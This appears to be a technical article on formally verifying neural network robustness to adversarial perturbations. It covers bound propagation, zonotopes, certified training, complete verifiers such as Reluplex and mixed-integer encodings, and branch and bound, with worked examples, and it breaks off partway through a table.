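# Formal verification of neural network robustness to adversarial perturbations

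## What a robustness query asks and how it can be answered

Formal verification of neural network robustness means trying to prove mathematically that small changes to an input cannot change the class a network assigns to it. It combines formal methods, which computer scientists developed to prove that programs behave as intended, with the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ slightly from ordinary ones and that a network misclassifies. A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier.

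The networks are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Small changes to the input can change the output. For example, light vandalism on a stop sign can make a self-driving car miss it (Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021).

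We cannot prove that a classifier is correct on every picture, because nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog. Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if we could, we would probably not need the network. Robustness is easy to state precisely because it only requires that the classifier's answer stay the same near one picture whose class is already known.

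### The ball, the margin and the query

A robustness query involves a network, an input x with correct class y, and a number ε. The ball around x with radius ε is the set of all inputs x′ that differ from x by at most ε in every coordinate. This way of measuring distance is called the L-infinity norm, and when x has two coordinates, the ball is a square. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 lets all the pixels change at once, each by up to a tenth of the full range.

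The margin m(x′) is the score of class y at x′ minus the highest score of any other class there. A positive margin means that the network classifies x′ correctly. A robustness query then asks:

is the minimum of m(x′), over all x′ in the ball, greater than zero?

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the robustness query in essentially this form. Others flip the sign and ask whether the largest lead of a wrong class stays below zero, which is equivalent. Some definitions require only that the predicted class stay the same as at x, whether or not it is correct. They differ from the margin definition above only when the network misclassifies x. In that case the margin query fails immediately, because the ball around x includes x.

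The answer depends on both the input and the radius. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a network from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft at five inputs and five radii. At one input, their verifier found a misclassified neighbour for radii 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05, and proved that none exists for 0.025 and 0.01. At another, it proved robustness at all five radii, taking 14,560 seconds at radius 0.1 and 6 seconds at 0.01. Since a ball contains every smaller ball with the same centre, a proof of robustness also holds at every smaller radius, and a misclassified neighbour also lies within every larger radius. Repeatedly halving the interval between a radius proved robust and one with a misclassified neighbour can therefore narrow down the critical radius, where the answer changes.

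### A network small enough to compute by hand

Most of the theory concerns networks built from weighted sums and rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between these two behaviours, the network is a linear function of its input. Switching lets the network represent nonlinear functions, which makes it useful but also hard to analyse.

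Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes. The correct class always scores 2.5, and the other class scores ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). The margin is therefore

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

Let the centre be (0, 0). There x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both zero, so the margin is 2.5. At the point (0.5, −1), x1 + x2 is −0.5, which the first ReLU turns into 0, and x1 − x2 is 1.5, which the second ReLU leaves unchanged. The margin is therefore 2.5 − 0 − 1.5 = 1. The network classifies both points correctly. With radius 1, the ball is the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. It contains both points, but the query covers every point in the square.

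### Proved, violated, unknown

A robustness query is violated if there is a single counterexample, which is an input inside the ball that the network classifies differently from the centre. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once and measuring its distance to the centre, regardless of how it was found.

Robustness cannot be proved by testing every point in the ball, because there are infinitely many. Even if only real digital images count, there are too many to test. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each. At radius 0.1, every pixel can take at least 26 values, so a single ball contains more than 10^1100 pictures. Testing a finite grid of points does not by itself prove robustness either. Katz and colleagues objected to an earlier method of this kind because its guarantee holds only if the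 chosen points represent the regions around them. Verifiers instead reason about whole sets of inputs at once, by bounding the network's output over the ball or by splitting the problem into cases.

A query is proved when the verifier succeeds and unknown when it stops with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Competition reports use "unsat" for proved and "sat" for violated because the labels refer to the conditions for a counterexample. In practice, verifiers search for an input that breaks the property, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. If the conditions for such an input are unsatisfiable, the property holds.

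A verifier is sound if it returns "proved" only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, so an incomplete verifier is useful only if it also proves a useful share of queries quickly. It typically does so by replacing the exact set of outputs that the ball can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the margin is positive throughout the larger set, it is also positive throughout the exact one. If it isn't, the query remains undecided, because the outputs that violate the property may be ones that the network never produces.

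An "unknown" result is therefore not evidence that an input is vulnerable. Complete verifiers can return it too. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one. In practice, though, a complete verifier will settle more queries if it is given more time.

### From single queries to verified accuracy

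A proof covers only the inputs in one ball around one input. It does not cover another picture of the same digit, or the same picture rotated by a few degrees if that moves it outside the ball. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs, but they could prove it only for small networks.

To describe a classifier as a whole, researchers therefore run the same query on many test inputs. Verified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust at the stated radius. The quantity of interest is the true robust accuracy, which is the share of all test inputs for which the margin is positive on the whole ball. Verified accuracy never exceeds it, since a sound verifier may miss robust inputs but never certifies a vulnerable one.

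Attacks search for counterexamples and give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Each counterexample proves that the network is not robust on an input, so the upper bound is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have no known counterexample. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test inputs correctly, an attack finds counterexamples for 200 of those, and a verifier proves 600 robust. Verified accuracy is then 60%, and the upper bound is 75%. The true robust accuracy lies between them, depending on how many of the 150 unresolved inputs are robust.

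The lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy sometimes coincide. For one MNIST classifier at radius 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found a counterexample for 4.38% of test samples and proved the rest robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at that radius is exactly 95.62%.

In more recent results, the gap between the two bounds varies considerably between networks. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the L2 norm, which limits the straight-line length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel (radii in the two norms are not comparable). Using branch-and-bound, a form of case splitting, the method proved 49.5% of inputs robust for a small MNIST network, with an upper bound of 50.5%. For a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the bounds were 49% and 63.5%.

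The lower bound depends as much on the verifier as on the network. For the same MNIST network and radius, an older bounding method called α-CROWN proved a lower bound of only 1.5%. A reader who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that this moderately robust network had almost no robustness.

Proofs from different sound verifiers can also be pooled, because an input needs only one valid proof. In an MNIST experiment in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026), a slower verifier alone proved 22% of inputs robust in 156 minutes. Running a faster verifier first, and the slower one only on the remaining inputs, proved 36% robust in 72 minutes. The upper bound on the share of robust inputs was 48% in both cases. The combination could prove more inputs robust because the slower verifier had failed to converge on some of them.

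### Why some queries must be hard

Better engineering will not eliminate unknown results. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. Exact robustness verification is also hard, because finding the exact minimum of the margin is NP-hard.

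Their argument translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT one looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with alternatives q1, q2 and q3 it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which equals 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the clauses gives an output that reaches the number of clauses exactly when every one of them holds. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any input reaches that output would quickly solve 3-SAT. The inputs range from 0 to 1 in each coordinate, and that cube is itself an L-infinity ball, with radius 0.5 around a centre whose coordinates are all 0.5.

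Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof. The component meant to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1 let all of them through. They replaced it with one that uses two ReLUs to compute |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. The theorem still holds, and they extended the hardness result to networks with just one layer.

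Once we know which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (returning zero), the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly decide whether that pattern allows a counterexample. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses the same pattern as a short certificate that a robustness query fails. Finding the right pattern is hard because n ReLUs can have up to 2^n patterns. The two-input network above has at most four, while the aircraft networks, with 300 ReLUs each, have up to about 10^90.

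Unless P = NP, no sound verifier can settle every query in time polynomial in the size of the network, so some queries will take very long or go unanswered. Verification can still be hard when the network has few inputs. The naive method is to list every region on which the network is linear. With d inputs, ℓ layers and n units per hidden layer, there can be on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) such regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method is essentially optimal in the worst case under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that implies 3-SAT takes exponential time.

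All of this concerns the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that their verifier never had to split on most of the 300 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues were able to verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of those units could not switch anywhere in the ball. The units that can switch, which researchers call unstable, make verification hard, and their number grows rapidly with the radius. This growth is probably much of the reason that verifying the same aircraft network at the same input took six seconds at one radius and four hours at another.

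## Proofs that bound the network's output

A verifier can compute a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the ball without working out which unstable ReLUs are on. If the bound is positive, it proves the query; otherwise the query remains unknown.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time. The smallest value of a weighted sum comes from multiplying each positive weight by the lower end of its input's range and each negative weight by the upper end. For a layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, this gives

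lower end of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper end of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A ReLU then turns a range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. All of this costs about as much as running the network a few times.

The two-input network from the previous section has margin 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), and the query has centre (0, 0) and radius 1. Both inputs range from −1 to 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each range from −2 to 2, and each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2. The lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is negative, so the query stays unknown.

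No point in the square gives an output near that value. The first ReLU outputs 2 only if x2 is 1, and the second only if x2 is −1. Intervals don't record that the two sums share an input, so IBP combines two worst cases that cannot occur together.

The loss of precision compounds from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this incidentally, when a memory-saving scheme required interval ranges inside some layers of a verifier that normally uses tighter ones. At radius 0.02, the output bounds of a two-layer MNIST network changed by no more than rounding error. Those of a four-layer network changed by up to 5.6, and those of a six-layer network by up to 792, which is far larger than any ordinary margin.

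Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which the intervals grow without limit while the true values stay small. At every step, a pair of numbers rotates by 45 degrees, shrinks by a factor of about 0.85, and receives a new disturbance of at most ε/2 in each coordinate. The pair never moves further than 4.7ε from zero. But the interval bounds form an upright square, which must grow to contain its rotated copy, so they widen by a factor of 1.2 per step and exceed 22,000ε after 50 steps. Numerical analysts have called this the wrapping effect since the 1960s. It disappears when all the weights that carry the numbers forward are non-negative, because then there is no cancellation that the intervals don't account for.

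### Linear bounds

Tracking shared inputs requires bounds that are functions of the input. Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, CROWN, in 2018, and Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published the closely related DeepPoly in 2019.

Both methods enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU is stable, one line is enough, since it either outputs zero or passes its input through. If it is unstable, its input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU then runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and rises to (u, u). It lies below the chord that joins its two ends,

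ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and above every line αz whose slope α is between 0 and 1.

The verifier starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs, and works backwards. It needs a lower bound, so it replaces each negatively weighted ReLU with its chord and each positively weighted ReLU with its lower line. The result is a linear function of the ReLU outputs one layer earlier, and the verifier repeats the replacement there. This back-substitution ends with a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of that function over the ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

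In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so the chord is z/2 + 1. Both ReLUs have a negative weight in the margin, and replacing them gives

m(x) ≥ 2.5 − [(x1 + x2)/2 + 1] − [(x1 − x2)/2 + 1] = 0.5 − x1.

The two x2 terms cancel, which they could not do with interval arithmetic. Since x1 is at most 1, the lower bound is −0.5. This is tighter than −1.5, but the answer to the query is still unknown.

The true minimum is 0.5. On the right-hand edge of the square, where x1 = 1, the two ReLUs output 1 + x2 and 1 − x2, which always add up to 2, and no other point gives a larger total. The same calculations work for any radius r:

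| Method | Bound at radius 1 | Bound at radius r | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 2.5 − 4r | r below 0.625 |
| Linear bounds | −0.5 | 2.5 − 3r | r below 0.833 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 2.5 − 2r | r below 1.25 |

The critical radius is 1.25, but a binary search that used only interval bounds as its verifier would find half that value. The largest radius that an incomplete verifier can prove is therefore only a lower bound on the critical radius.

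In deeper networks, the verifier also needs the range of every ReLU's input before it can bound the margin, because the chord depends on l and u. CROWN obtains these ranges by running the back-substitution from each hidden layer in turn, as if its units were outputs. This step accounts for most of CROWN's extra computation compared with IBP. Vorobyov and Ilyushin lost their tight bounds by reducing this computation.

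### Zonotopes

Zonotope analysis also preserves shared inputs, but it works forward through the network. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, called generators, each scaled by a coefficient between −1 and 1. The square in the example has two generators with coefficients e1 and e2, so x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The two sums are then e1 + e2 and e1 − e2, and the shared coefficients record how the sums depend on each other.

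A ReLU is not linear, so the resulting set is no longer a zonotope. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to approximate the nonlinear function by a linear one and add an interval that covers the error. In the example, ReLU(z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so the method writes it as z/2 + 1/2 + e3/2, where e3 is a new coefficient. The second ReLU gets its own coefficient, e4. The two outputs add up to e1 + 1 + (e3 + e4)/2, which is at most 3, and the bound on the margin is again −0.5.

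One forward pass gives a set that encloses all the outputs, and a verifier can check any property of the outputs against it, but every unstable ReLU adds a generator. Albarghouthi notes that practical verifiers drop some generators heuristically to stay fast. The idea came from Girard's 2005 work on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and Gehr and colleagues brought it to neural networks in 2018.

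### Choosing the lower lines

The chord is the tightest possible line above a ReLU, but the slope α of the line below the ReLU can be chosen. DeepPoly sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. This slope is not always the best one for a given query.

Suppose a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 has the margin 0.25 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x. The ReLU has a positive weight, so the verifier replaces it with its lower bound αx and obtains 0.25 + (α − 0.5)x. If the slope α is 0 or 1, the minimum is −0.25 and the query is unknown. If α is 0.5, x cancels out and the bound is 0.25, which proves the query. This bound is exact because the margin at x = 0 is 0.25.

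α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent. It gives every unstable ReLU its own slope, computes how the bound changes with each slope, and adjusts them all to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the optimiser can stop at any moment without endangering soundness. In a deep network, the slopes also tighten the ranges l and u of later layers, and with them the chords.

α-CROWN cannot tighten the bound for the two-input network. Both ReLUs have negative weights, so only their chords enter the bound, and the ranges that determine the chords are already exact. The bound is therefore −0.5 for every choice of slopes.

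### The limit on relaxing each ReLU separately

Using both lower lines at once would not help either. The lines 0 and z and the chord form a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. A linear program can minimise the margin over all the triangles together, and no method that encloses each ReLU separately can get a better bound from the same ranges. At the point (1, 0), both sums are 1 and both ReLUs output 1, but each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5. The linear program's minimum is therefore at most 2.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −0.5.

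In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The optimal bounds did not substantially reduce the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. This suggests that better optimisation of the same relaxation would gain little on such networks, and that α-CROWN on its own has the same limit.

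The barrier applies only to methods that treat ReLUs one at a time. In the example, a single inequality about both ReLUs removes the whole gap:

ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 + 1.

The two sides of the inequality are equal at all four corners of the square. Since the left side is convex and the right side is linear, the inequality holds throughout the square. Substituting it into the margin gives m(x) ≥ 1.5 − x1, which is at least 0.5. This proves the query, and the bound is exact.

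Multi-neuron relaxations use inequalities that constrain groups of ReLUs jointly. The number of possible groups and inequalities grows very quickly, so these methods have to select which groups to use. Semidefinite programming links neurons in another way. A ReLU with input z and output a satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The last condition contains products, so the method treats every product of two variables as a new unknown and arranges the unknowns in a matrix. It then requires only that this matrix be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that every matrix of actual products satisfies. Because the matrix includes products of different neurons, it can rule out combinations of values that are allowed when each ReLU is relaxed separately to a triangle.

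Maleki and colleagues describe semidefinite bounds as the strongest of the common convex relaxations, but note that they require so much computation that they are limited to small networks unless the solver takes shortcuts. One hybrid, SDP-CROWN, adds constraints from the semidefinite problem to ordinary linear bound propagation. In *(DNN)²*, Rosen (2026) starts from an exact convex formulation of the problem, which is NP-hard to solve, and relaxes it to a semidefinite problem in which the matrix entries must also be non-negative. Rosen solves this with a factorisation that scales better. The bounds were consistently tighter than standard semidefinite ones and often equal to the exact answer.

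Because exact verification is NP-hard, no fast relaxation is likely to be exact on every network. When a relaxation is too loose to settle a query, most current verifiers split the query into cases. Each case fixes an unstable ReLU as either active or inactive, so that ReLU no longer needs to be approximated.

### Training networks for tight bounds

The bounds are tighter for some weights than for others, so certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss that it minimises.

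Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin at the training input. Adversarial training uses the margin at the worst input an attack finds in the ball. The attack may miss the worst point, so this loss is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Interval training uses the IBP bound on the margin, which gives an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. For the two-input network at radius 1, the ordinary loss is 0.08, the true worst-case loss is 0.47, and the interval loss is 1.70.

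The interval loss falls only if the network's intervals stay narrow from layer to layer. Using smaller weights and avoiding paths whose effects cancel, like the two x2 terms above, can keep them narrow. Interval bounds are then only slightly loose, and a modern verifier's bounds are tighter still. These restrictions also rule out functions that would classify ordinary images better.

Oddly, training on tighter bounds gives worse results. Melis and colleagues attribute this to two problems identified in earlier work by Jovanović and colleagues and by Mao and colleagues. Tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise, and training on them does not make the network's intervals tight, as training on intervals does.

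Recent methods soften the restriction by mixing the two losses. MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, minimises

(1 − w) · attack loss + w · interval loss,

with a weight w between 0 and 1. With w = 0.01, the loss in the example would be 0.49, barely above the true worst case. The mixture may be below the true worst-case loss, so it guarantees nothing in itself. The guarantee comes from a verifier that runs after training. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes the attack term. It first trains a "teacher" network adversarially, and then trains a second network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, while keeping the interval loss.

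Melis and colleagues compared these methods on a seven-layer convolutional network, using a verifier that combines linear bounds with case splitting. The table gives ordinary accuracy first and verified accuracy second, in percent. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | TinyImageNet, radius 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
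| Adversarial (the teacher) | 88.67 / near 0 | 73.55 / near 0 | 46.78 / near 0 |
| Intervals only | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, training on intervals alone lowers ordinary accuracy by 21 points compared with the teacher, while AD-CERT limits the drop to about 9 points. At the larger radius, AD-CERT still lowers accuracy by 20 points, and nearly two-thirds of the test images remain without a proof. On MNIST at radius 0.1, ordinary accuracy falls only from 99.47% to 99.25%, with 98.53% verified.

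The "near 0" entries are based on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds each. If it could prove one image in ten, it would still fail on ten random images about a third of the time, but even a 10% rate would be far below the upper bound. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, a strong attack failed on 72.41% of images for the teacher, so the teacher's robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below that. For the AD-CERT network, the lower and upper bounds are 65.08% and 68.39%. Certified training lowered accuracy but produced a network whose robustness we know to within about three points, though we don't know whether the teacher is more robust.

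The interval loss can be effective even with a small weight. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues varied the weight between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering it raised ordinary accuracy and, at first, verified accuracy too, but verified accuracy collapsed below a certain weight.

SortNet, an architecture that limits by design how fast its outputs can change, reached a verified accuracy of 40.39% at the larger CIFAR-10 radius, well above every ReLU network in the table. Maleki and colleagues warn that a network trained against one kind of bound can get a poor result from a verifier that uses another, so a low verified accuracy may come from this mismatch.

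### Size and memory

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors (GPUs). Memory is usually the limiting factor, because the verifier has to store the weights and the coefficients of all its linear functions.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing this load between two GPUs with 48 GB each. The first splits both the weights and the coefficients. For a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, it cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per GPU, but in deeper networks it forced them to fall back on intervals. The second splits only the stored weights and reassembles each matrix just before use. It leaves every bound unchanged to the last bit, and it cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

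Neither scheme removes the main obstacle for α-CROWN, which is storing the slopes. The verifier needs a separate slope for every combination of unit, output being bounded and case handled in parallel. For a six-layer MNIST network with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 GB when the verifier handled 4,096 cases at once. For a large residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the weights took up 95 MB and the slopes more than 4 GB. α-CROWN still proved the one query run on that network, without any splitting. This shows that the computation fits into memory, but not how often it succeeds.

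The networks a verifier can handle also depend on software support. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which concerns networks that compress and transmit images, found that the main bound-propagation tools did not natively support two layer types used in such networks. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) rewrote α-CROWN in C++ with competitive performance. It had existed only in Python, which made it awkward to build into other verifiers.

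### Transformers and recurrent networks

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Their attention layers compute how much each token (a word or part of a word) should use information from the others. To do this, they multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then apply a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to one.

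Products have linear bounds too. If q is at least ql and k is at least kl, then (q − ql)(k − kl) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

qk ≥ ql·k + kl·q − ql·kl.

The upper ends of the two ranges give a second lower bound in the same way. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, so a verifier can choose the weights much as α-CROWN chooses its slopes. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two adjustable families of linear bounds for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

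*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) reports that a tighter bound on the softmax can prove more queries than a long search. On selected small attention blocks at radius 0.05, it proved 62.5% of queries in less than a tenth of a second each, while a verifier that split the problem into cases for up to 600 seconds proved 50%. The advantage depends on the softmax being the loosest part of the bound. α-CROWN did better at radius 0.03 on a block with a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output.

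Current methods can verify a whole transformer only when it is small or the guarantee is weaker. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran verification on a vision transformer with about 75,000 parameters, which took 1 GB of memory for 0.3 MB of weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a zonotope method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to check whether its next token stays the same when the vectors representing the input text change slightly. At radius 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples.

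These certificates are not quite proofs, because the method relies on a safety factor that may fail on untested inputs. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples but also produced unsound results. With a factor of 2, it produced no unsound results in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller language model, but this evidence resembles a statistical guarantee more than a proof.

Xie and Alanwar write that transformer verifiers now work on models the size of GPT-2, and cite ZonoGPT, a zonotope method that Duong, Le and Nguyen published in 2026. Current language models are far larger. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that formal methods still apply only to small networks, but that proofs of individual properties should become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

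Recurrent networks read text one token at a time, and the text may have any length. Most verifiers treat each token as another layer, so the amount of computation grows with the text, and wrapping can ruin the bounds. Xie and Alanwar study models such as Mamba, which update each number in their memory by multiplying it by a non-negative factor and adding something new. Because the factors are never negative, the update itself causes no wrapping, and they derive a certificate that requires an amount of computation independent of the text's length. It covers a document preceded by any number of copies of a perturbed passage. In other recurrent networks, such as gated recurrent units, the intervals became useless after a few dozen tokens, while zonotopes lasted longer the more generators they were allowed.

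Training also affected the results. When Xie and Alanwar included their certificate in the loss, small models of a simplified gated type kept their ordinary accuracy above 80% on one task in every training run. They also kept almost as many certificates as for the document alone. Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs.

For language models, most points in a ball around the input vectors correspond to no text, and a proof for a small ball may not cover even a single synonym. Xie and Alanwar therefore also enclose each word's vector and those of up to eight close synonyms in the smallest possible box, so that one proof covers every combination of substitutions. These boxes can be much larger than the balls in the GPT-2 experiment, and larger boxes give looser bounds.

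## Proofs that split the problem into cases

Complete verifiers split the query into cases to settle what bounding leaves undecided. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, report results for a small convolutional MNIST network that classified 88 of 100 images correctly. Zonotope bounds proved 56 of the 88 robust at radius 0.1. A complete verifier proved 69 robust and showed that the other 19 were vulnerable, but it took 28 hours.

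### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues based Reluplex, their 2017 verifier for the aircraft networks, on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex searches for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep every variable within its bounds. It repeatedly moves an out-of-bounds variable back within its bounds and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true, which may push some of them out of bounds. If no other variable can be adjusted to allow this, there is no solution.

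The weighted sums in a network are linear equations, but the ReLUs are not. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to violate the equation output = max(0, input). When all variables are within bounds, it looks for a pair that violates this equation and changes one of the two values to repair it.

Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to know whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and the equation for the sum then requires one of the ReLUs, say the first, to output 0.5 as well. The input of that ReLU is still 0, which doesn't match its output. Raising the input to 0.5 fixes this, and forces x to 0.5 and the input of the second ReLU to −0.5. The second ReLU correctly outputs 0, so Reluplex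 has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting into cases based on which ReLUs are on.

Reluplex can also keep repairing the same pair of variables without reaching a solution. After five repairs to a pair, it splits the problem into two cases, solving first with the ReLU on and then with it off. Each split also narrows the ranges of other variables, which often determines whether further ReLUs are on or off without splitting on them. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

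If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current case is impossible and Reluplex backtracks, sometimes by several splits at once. For example, if a contradiction found after eight nested splits follows from the fifth, Reluplex can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth together. Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems have long used this technique, called conflict analysis.

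Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about two of the aircraft networks, with a four-hour limit per query. Two of the four logic solvers solved none of the queries, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and ran out of time on the five that required case splitting. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

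### The mixed-integer encoding

Tjeng and colleagues nevertheless showed that a general-purpose optimiser can verify large networks if it receives the problem in the right form. Their verifier, MIPVerify, writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output y. The encoding adds a binary variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, and four inequalities:

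y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, and together with y ≥ z this gives y = z. If a is 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0. The remaining inequalities force z ≥ 0 in the first case and z ≤ 0 in the second. A stable ReLU needs no binary variable, since y = z or y = 0 describes it completely.

The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, not just the whole numbers 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the last two inequalities gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the chord from the previous section. This linear program is therefore the triangle relaxation, and it has the same minimum of −0.5 for the two-input network at radius 1. At the point (1, 0), which attains this minimum, both binary variables equal 0.75. The solver then picks a binary variable with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one copy of the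 problem and to 1 in another, and solves both.

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but wide ranges make the linear program loose and leave more ReLUs with a binary variable. MIPVerify therefore does a lot of computation to narrow the ranges before it starts on the query. For each unit, it can solve two smaller optimisation problems, one for the lowest possible input and one for the highest, and it uses heuristics to choose when to skip this step.

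### Branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that Reluplex and the mixed-integer verifiers are both forms of branch and bound, a general method from optimisation. Most complete verifiers now use it in the following form:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the ball. If it is positive, the query is proved.
2. Otherwise, run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If the margin there is negative or zero, this input is a counterexample and the search ends.
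3. Otherwise, pick an unstable ReLU and split the problem into one case where its input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. Alternatively, pick an input coordinate and cut its range in two.
4. Repeat from step 1 for each case. A case with a positive bound, or with no inputs in it, is closed.
5. When every case is closed, the query is proved.

The cases form a tree, with the whole ball at the root and the closed cases as leaves. For the two-input network at radius 1, with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the tree looks like this:

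| Case | Linear lower bound on the margin | Lowest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.5 | closed |
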